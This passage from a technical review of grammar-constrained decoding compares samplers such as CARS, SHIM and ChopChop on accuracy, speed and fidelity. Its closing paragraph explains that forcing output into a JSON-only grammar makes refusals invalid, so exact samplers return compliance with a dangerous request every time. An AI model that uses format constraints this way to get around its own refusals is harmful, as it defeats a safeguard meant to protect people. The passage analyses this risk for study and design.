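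The tree can also use a lot of memory. Its median size was 431 MB in the paper's measurements, but it reached 285 GB on one planning task. A theorem in the paper shows that each attempt is expected to rule out no more probability than the one before. A user can therefore stop updating the tree after a while and keep sampling from it. The samples remain exact, and the early attempts will usually have brought most of the gain. On the planning task, stopping the updates after 100 samples would have limited the tree to about 2.5 GB.

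### Predicting c from the parser's state

A tree of stored probabilities is valid for only one prompt, so CARS and ASAp must start again when the prompt changes. In August 2026, Özgü and colleagues proposed SHIM, which does most of its work in advance. It follows the exact rule for the next token, but a small trained model supplies the value of c.

The small model takes as input the candidate token and the parser and lexer states that masking software already keeps. The parser's state describes the position in the grammar after the last complete symbol, and the lexer's state describes the symbol in progress. If the output so far is "(bv", the parser's state reflects only the bracket, while the lexer's state narrows the symbol in progress to "bvand", "bvlshr" or "bvor".

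To train SHIM for a grammar, Özgü and colleagues let the language model write 1,000 strings freely. They ran each string through the parser and recorded the states and the chosen token at every step, and whether the finished string was valid. They then fitted a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict validity from these records. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the prediction and rescales. The mask remains in place, so every output is still valid.

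SHIM predicts an average value of c over the prefixes that share a parser state. Those prefixes can have different values of c, so the estimate can't be exact in general.

The main test used Mistral-7B on 14 bit-vector grammars. The table gives the mean KL divergence over these grammars and the average time per sample:

| Method | Mean KL divergence | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
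| ASAp, at most 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, logistic regression on the next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression was more faithful than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars, and was even slightly faster. Özgü and colleagues suggest that it avoids early choices that lead to long endings under masking. It also improved on masking for three of four database queries. The exception was the only query that joined two tables.

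ASAp did worse than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars, but this is weak evidence of how well it eventually performs, because the test stopped at 100 samples, whereas Park and colleagues drew 2,000. The time difference is real, though it depends partly on the software. On the full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample.

These KL values are also not comparable with those from D'Antoni's group. SHIM's evaluation measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the target to the method, which penalises a sampler for leaving out likely strings. It counts only the valid strings that the model produced in 1,000 unconstrained runs, and rescales both distributions over that set. If masking or SHIM gives too much probability to a string that the unconstrained model almost never writes, this measure will usually miss the error.

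SHIM's training also relies on the model producing valid strings fairly often. With P(L) at 0.004, a thousand unconstrained runs would yield about four valid strings, too few to learn much from. P(L) was much higher on the bit-vector and SQL tasks. In a small speed comparison on those tasks, CARS rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts, so it needed about two attempts for each exact sample. CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid string, and the Markov chain was 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM per valid string.

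Setting up SHIM takes 1,000 free runs, which at 3.40 seconds each last 57 minutes if run one after another, plus at most five minutes of fitting. SHIM's logistic regression saves that much time over ASAp after about 260 samples, or sooner if the free runs are done in parallel. *GrammarRL* also moves computation into training, but it trains the language model itself to maximise a reward, not to match the target distribution.

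### Backtracking, weighted samples and speculative decoding

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) lets the model write until it makes an error, then backtracks a random distance. It rules out the error and keeps each earlier token with a probability that depends on how much ruling out the error changed that token's own probability, so it usually goes back only a few tokens. The method isn't exact, because it reconsiders earlier tokens only after an error. In a test with three-letter strings where the grammar allowed only one string beginning with A, its KL divergence was 0.154, compared with 0.384 for masking. The paper's "ASAp" baseline reached 0.0014, but it restarts after each error instead of masking, so it is a form of adaptive rejection sampling. When the task was to write text without a certain vowel, this baseline needed 321 model evaluations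 per output token, compared with 4.2 for backtracking.

Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lew and colleagues used in 2023, grows several strings in parallel under masking. It multiplies each string's weight by Z at every step, which cancels masking's division by Z. From time to time, it drops strings with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. In the example, a string that starts with 0 ends with a weight of 1/16, and one that starts with 1 keeps a weight of 1. The result approaches the target distribution as the number of parallel strings grows. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) made this practical for constraints that are slow to check. Its method tests only the tokens it draws, and estimates Z from the rejected ones. On a pattern-matching task, drawing tokens this way took 0.13 seconds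 per string, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking the whole vocabulary. On database queries, five weighted strings took 5.33 seconds, compared with 1.07 seconds for a single unweighted one.

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens, which the large model checks together. The check is designed to make the output follow the large model's distribution exactly. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that with a grammar mask, the output follows masking's distribution instead of the target. Checking against the exact rule would fix this, but it requires c. They compared several estimates of c for balanced brackets and a toy language model. Masking's total variation distance from the target was 0.418. Looking one token ahead lowered it to 0.359 with almost no extra computation, although the same estimate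 gave worse results on some JSON formats. Eight trial continuations per candidate token lowered it to 0.018 but needed 86 model runs for each position.

### Exactness, cost per sample and set-up

The table below measures computation in complete generations. This somewhat overstates the computation Uniform and Priority need, because they rewrite only part of the string at each step.

| Method | Follows the target distribution? | Cost per sample | Set-up |
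|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | No | 1 | None |
| Rejection sampling | Exactly | 1/P(L) on average | None |
| ASAp | After enough draws | 1 per draw, but early draws are biased | New tree for each prompt |
| Markov chain | After enough steps | 1 per step | None |
| CARS | Exactly | At most 1/P(L) on average, falling over time | New tree for each prompt |
| SHIM | Approximately | About 1 | 1,000 free generations and a few minutes of fitting |
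| Approximately Aligned Decoding | Approximately | From about 1 to several | None |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | With enough parallel strings | 1 per parallel string | None |

If the model satisfies the grammar more than one time in ten, plain rejection sampling is exact and takes less computation than a ten-step Markov chain, and CARS needs no more attempts than rejection sampling. When valid output is rarer, CARS is most useful for drawing many samples from one prompt, as long as the invalid outputs share early branches that it can rule out. If they don't, the Markov chain is safer because it returns a valid string after any number of steps. SHIM suits a service that applies the same grammar to many requests and needs quick answers. But c depends on the prompt as well as the grammar, and Özgü and colleagues report no test of a correction trained on one prompt and used on another.

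## What faithful sampling does for meeting a formal specification

A faithful sampler reproduces the model's preferences among valid programs, but a user usually wants a program that does a particular job. The 2024 problem of turning "Nancy FreeHafer" and three other names into initials shows the difference. This program solves it:

(str.++ (str.at name 0) (str.++ "." (str.++ (str.at name (+ 1 (str.indexof name " " 0))) ".")))

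The operation str.++ joins two strings, str.at picks out one character, counting from zero, and str.indexof finds the space.

### Validity, fidelity and correctness

A program is valid if it belongs to the grammar, but a valid program can still be wrong. For example, the one-word program "name" is valid but returns the full name unchanged. The grammar also excludes a shorter correct program that joins all four pieces with a single str.++. The standard language allows this, but this problem's grammar gives str.++ exactly two arguments.

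A program is correct if it meets the logical specification. Here a checker can test that by running the program on the four names. The bit-vector problem described earlier has a condition on every pair of four-bit numbers, so a checker could try all 256 pairs. With 32-bit numbers there would be 2⁶⁴ pairs, too many to try, and the user would need a solver, which reasons about all inputs at once. Even a correct program may not do what the user wanted. The one above turns "Mary Ann Smith" into "M.A.", and none of the four examples rules that out.

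Fidelity is a property of the sampler, so nobody can judge it from a single program. Faithful sampling also doesn't replace the checker, which establishes that a program is correct. The user can keep drawing until a program passes the check, and the sampler affects how long that takes. On the initials problem, at the success rates from 2024, it takes about 6 draws with masking and 29 with ASAp.

### Faults in masking engines

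Masking guarantees validity only if the engine computes the right mask. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park and colleagues tested several engines on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python. XGrammar failed to compile the Java grammar, and on the other two it either entered an infinite loop or crashed. SynCode masked valid tokens on the Go grammar with all three token vocabularies in the test. These results describe only the versions available at the time.

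Park and colleagues do not guarantee that their engine, GreatGramma, is free of bugs, though its 900 lines of Python make it easier to test. One known limitation is that it would read the two closing brackets of "List<List<T>>" in Java as the operator ">>". The Java grammar in the test avoided this problem by leaving out generic types.

If an engine lets an invalid token through, an ordinary parser will catch the error in the finished output. If it masks a valid token, every output still parses, but some correct programs may become impossible to generate. CARS would also stop being exact, because it permanently rules out whatever the mask forbids. Even with a perfect mask, the model may never finish a string. Parys and colleagues note that it may keep opening brackets without closing them.

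### Why fidelity might improve correctness

The argument for faithful sampling assumes that a well-trained model already gives good programs more probability than bad ones. Masking distorts these preferences, so a sampler that restores them should produce more correct programs. Park and colleagues state this assumption in the 2024 paper, where they expect ASAp to help when the model has "learned" to solve the task. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* likewise assumes that the model is good at writing useful test files.

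Rejection sampling directly tests the premise because its valid outputs come from the target distribution. The share of those outputs that are correct programs estimates the probability of a correct program under that distribution.

But the premise alone is not enough, because masking may favour correct programs even more than the model does. Masking overweights programs for which the model put unusually high probability on forbidden tokens during generation, and those programs aren't necessarily wrong. In the bit-vector problem, #x8 is a correct answer, but the solved examples in the prompt may lead the model to write the constant as #b1000. The mask removes the "b" and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens, which makes every program that starts with a constant more likely, including the correct one.

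### A limit on the distortion

Masking cannot do much harm when the model rarely breaks the grammar. Masking and the target both divide P(w) by a number no greater than 1, so each gives every valid string at least the probability P(w). The two distributions therefore share at least the total of P(w) over all valid strings, which is P(L). Total variation distance is 1 minus the probability that two distributions share, so

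distance between masking and the target ≤ 1 − P(L)

The right-hand side is the model's rate of invalid output. Total variation is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event, including that the program is correct. If a model writes valid output 99% of the time, replacing masking with a perfectly faithful sampler can therefore change the success rate by at most one percentage point.

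For the uniform model and the grammar with seventeen valid strings, the bound is 15/32, or about 0.47, and the actual distance is 0.44. For the grammar that accepts only 00000 and 10000, the bound is 15/16 but the distance is zero. A high rate of invalid output therefore allows large distortion but does not guarantee it.

The bound can also be loose when all valid strings begin in the same way. On a SyGuS problem that allowed only one first token, Parys and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B put 27.7% of its probability on "(set" and 8.0% on "(check". The grammar allowed neither, so the bound is at least 0.357. But masking rescales every valid program equally at that step, so removing this probability causes no distortion. Measuring how often the model breaks the grammar after that first token gives a tighter bound.

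### Results on queries, molecules and test files

Parys and colleagues compared samplers on tasks where they could also measure the quality of the output. These are their results with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Masking | Markov chain, ten steps | Plain rejection | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries with the right result | 0.525 | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.578 |
| Molecules that are chemically valid | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
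| Molecules in the requested class | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Lines of an XML parser reached in testing | 7,115 | 7,965 | Too few valid files | 7,985 |

The clearest evidence comes from the queries, which were tested on 1,034 plain-English questions from the Spider benchmark. A query counted as right if it returned the same result as a reference query. CARS answered about 55 more questions correctly than masking, a gap roughly four times the standard deviation between runs. Plain rejection did as well as CARS, as expected, because both sample from the same distribution. The benefit therefore comes from sampling faithfully, which CARS does with less computation than plain rejection.

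These figures also support the premise. On average, the model put about 58% of its valid probability on queries that returned the right result. The other 42% went to valid queries that did not, which faithful sampling does not correct. Plain rejection's 2.06 attempts per query imply an average P(L) of at least about 0.49, so the bound would have allowed accuracy to change by up to 0.51, about ten times the actual change.

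For the molecules, the model wrote formulas in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. The grammar enforced the notation and the chemical group that defines each of three classes, such as acrylates. RDKit, a chemistry program, then checked whether each formula described a possible molecule. It rejected 30% of the formulas produced by masking, even though they all followed the grammar. The model has probably learned chemical regularities that the grammar lacks, and masking pushes it towards formulas it would rarely write otherwise. The evidence is weaker than for the queries because there were only three trials and the standard deviations were large (0.16 for masking and 0.09 for CARS).

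The XML result comes from fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by mutating a set of starting files and running the software on the results. Varied starting files help the fuzzer reach more of the code, so the distribution they are sampled from matters directly. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, each method supplied 100 starting files, and the fuzzer ran for an hour in each of five trials. On the database engine SQLite, the fuzzer reached 28.26% of the code's branches with files from masking and 33.70% with files from the Markov chain that used the Priority rule. For an XML parser, the figures were 10.67% and 12.81%.

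Greater fidelity did not always mean better coverage. Of the Markov chain's three rules, Priority gave the best coverage on SQLite but was not the most faithful, although the differences were small. ASAp's files for SQLite had a higher KL divergence than masking's, yet they reached 29.91% of branches. CARS was more faithful than the Markov chain on XML but reached only 20 more lines, out of nearly 8,000. A fuzzer needs files that differ in useful ways, and the model's distribution only approximates that. The Markov chain paper suggests that Priority may do well because it explores variants of the same file.

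The string problems from 2024 also weigh against a simple link between fidelity and correctness, though only weakly, given ASAp's slow convergence.

### Training the model instead

If the model's preferences are the problem, changing the model may help more than sampling from it faithfully. *GrammarRL*, from September 2026, changes the model through reinforcement learning, without labelled answers. The model being trained generates several valid outputs for each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. A "direct" reward measures how probable the output is given the input. A "reverse" reward measures how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output, which penalises vague answers. After training, the model uses ordinary masking and picks the most probable permitted token at each step.

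The direct reward also tests the premise, because it trains the model to produce outputs that were already probable under the original model. Used alone, it improved translation into sign-language notation and the recognition of names in text at all three model sizes. On sorting scientific abstracts into fields, it lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 0.384 to 0.288, barely changed the 3-billion-parameter model's score, and raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.478 to 0.513. The original model's probability was thus usually, but not always, a good guide to quality. Only the two rewards together improved on the untrained model in every case.

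With its default settings, the smallest trained model scored 0.554 on sign-language notation, while importance sampling, which draws ten masked outputs and weights them to correct the bias, scored 0.302. On names, the model roughly tied with sequential Monte Carlo, scoring 0.577 to its 0.578. On abstracts, it scored 0.400, below importance sampling's 0.442. These results do not show that training beats faithful sampling in general, because the comparison left out ASAp, CARS and the Markov chain. The sampling methods it did include also used extra scores for quality and returned only their best output, so they did not draw from the target distribution.

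Training also has to start again when the grammar changes, and it cannot replace the mask. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, concludes that autoregressive training alone cannot reach the ideal constrained distribution. One obstacle is that a trained model still leaves some probability on invalid tokens, so it needs a mask or a final check.

### Constraints on types and meaning

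Sometimes the specification can become part of the constraint. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which Polikarpova and D'Antoni co-authored, presents a framework for this. The user supplies a grammar and "pruners", functions that take a set of programs and remove those that break a rule.

In ChopChop's introductory example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose it has written "1+2". ChopChop works out every program that this text could still become. The set is infinite, but ChopChop stores it as a finite graph with loops. It then applies the pruners and checks whether any program is left. If the next token were "+", the 2 would be a complete number, and since 2 is even, no valid program would remain. The token "2" is allowed, because the text could still become 1+221.

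No procedure can decide in every case whether a suitable program remains. A pruner may therefore keep programs it should remove, and the model may reach a dead end. ChopChop still never returns a program that breaks the rules, as long as finished programs can be checked reliably.

Nagy and colleagues tested two kinds of rule. In ten refactoring tasks, the new program had to be equivalent to the original under a list of rewrite rules, such as x + y = y + x. In 72 TypeScript tasks, the program had to be well typed, meaning for example that it never passes text to a function that expects a number. The table adds up the successes of three models at five temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is:

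| Task | Runs | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | 150 | 0 | 0 | 118 |
| Refactoring, with markers around the code | 150 | 26 | 39 | 124 |
| TypeScript | 1,080 | 781 | 651 | 932 |

In one refactoring run, the grammar accepted a sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". In the language, a function call is a name followed by its arguments, so the English words parsed as calls. ChopChop rules out such text because a program full of undefined names cannot be equivalent to the original.

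The TypeScript figures are weaker evidence of correctness, because a run counted as a success if the program compiled. One task was to find the next perfect square after a given number, and a function that returned its input unchanged would have passed. The grammar-only runs did worse than the unconstrained ones, probably because the grammar covered only part of TypeScript. An earlier type-checking method that supports more of the language succeeded in 1,035 runs.

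ChopChop does not correct the distortion from masking, because removing a rejected token and drawing again gives the same probabilities as a mask. In one example, a model declared a variable as constant and later needed to change it. A type constraint would forbid the change but not the earlier declaration, which was legal when the model wrote it. Nagy and colleagues report that after such conflicts the model usually fails to recover and may fill the rest of the program with blank space or comments.

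Faithful sampling could help here by making the model less likely to choose openings it can't finish well. CARS should be compatible with such checks, since it remains exact even if it skips the check at some positions. Speed would be an obstacle, because CARS normally has to check every token in the vocabulary. ChopChop checks only the tokens the model proposes, and accepts the first one 96.4% of the time.

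D'Antoni has presented these two lines of work as parts of one programme. In a 2024 project summary, D'Antoni and colleagues argue that code models now have millions of users and "need to be aligned with specs", and they propose using constrained decoding to force output to meet a specification. In *Constraining Chaos*, a 2025 talk at UC Riverside, D'Antoni described decoding that is "faithful to the model yet governed by rules" and looked forward to "reliably correct output". So far, CARS keeps sampling faithful to the model when the rules are a grammar, while ChopChop enforces rules about meaning but does not preserve that faithfulness. "Reliably correct" is also justified only when the rules capture everything the user needs, which they nearly do in refactoring but do not in the TypeScript tasks.

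### Errors and preferences that fidelity preserves

The 2024 paper ends with the hope of more "trustworthy" generation. Faithful sampling makes output more trustworthy only in that the constraint no longer adds its own bias. The model's bias among valid outputs remains. If the grammar accepts both a secure and an insecure way of storing passwords, and the model gives the insecure one a higher probability, a faithful sampler will return the insecure one more often. To prevent that, a developer has to change the model or the prompt, or add a rule that excludes the insecure program.

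Unwanted behaviour can be more common in the target distribution than in the model's unconstrained output. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in plain English 99 times in 100 and complies by returning a JSON object once in 100. If the grammar accepts only JSON, the refusals are invalid and the target distribution consists entirely of compliance. Every output from rejection sampling, CARS or any other exact method would then comply with the request. The developer could extend the format to allow a refusal in JSON, but a faithful sampler would produce one only in proportion to the probability the model gives to refusing in that form.
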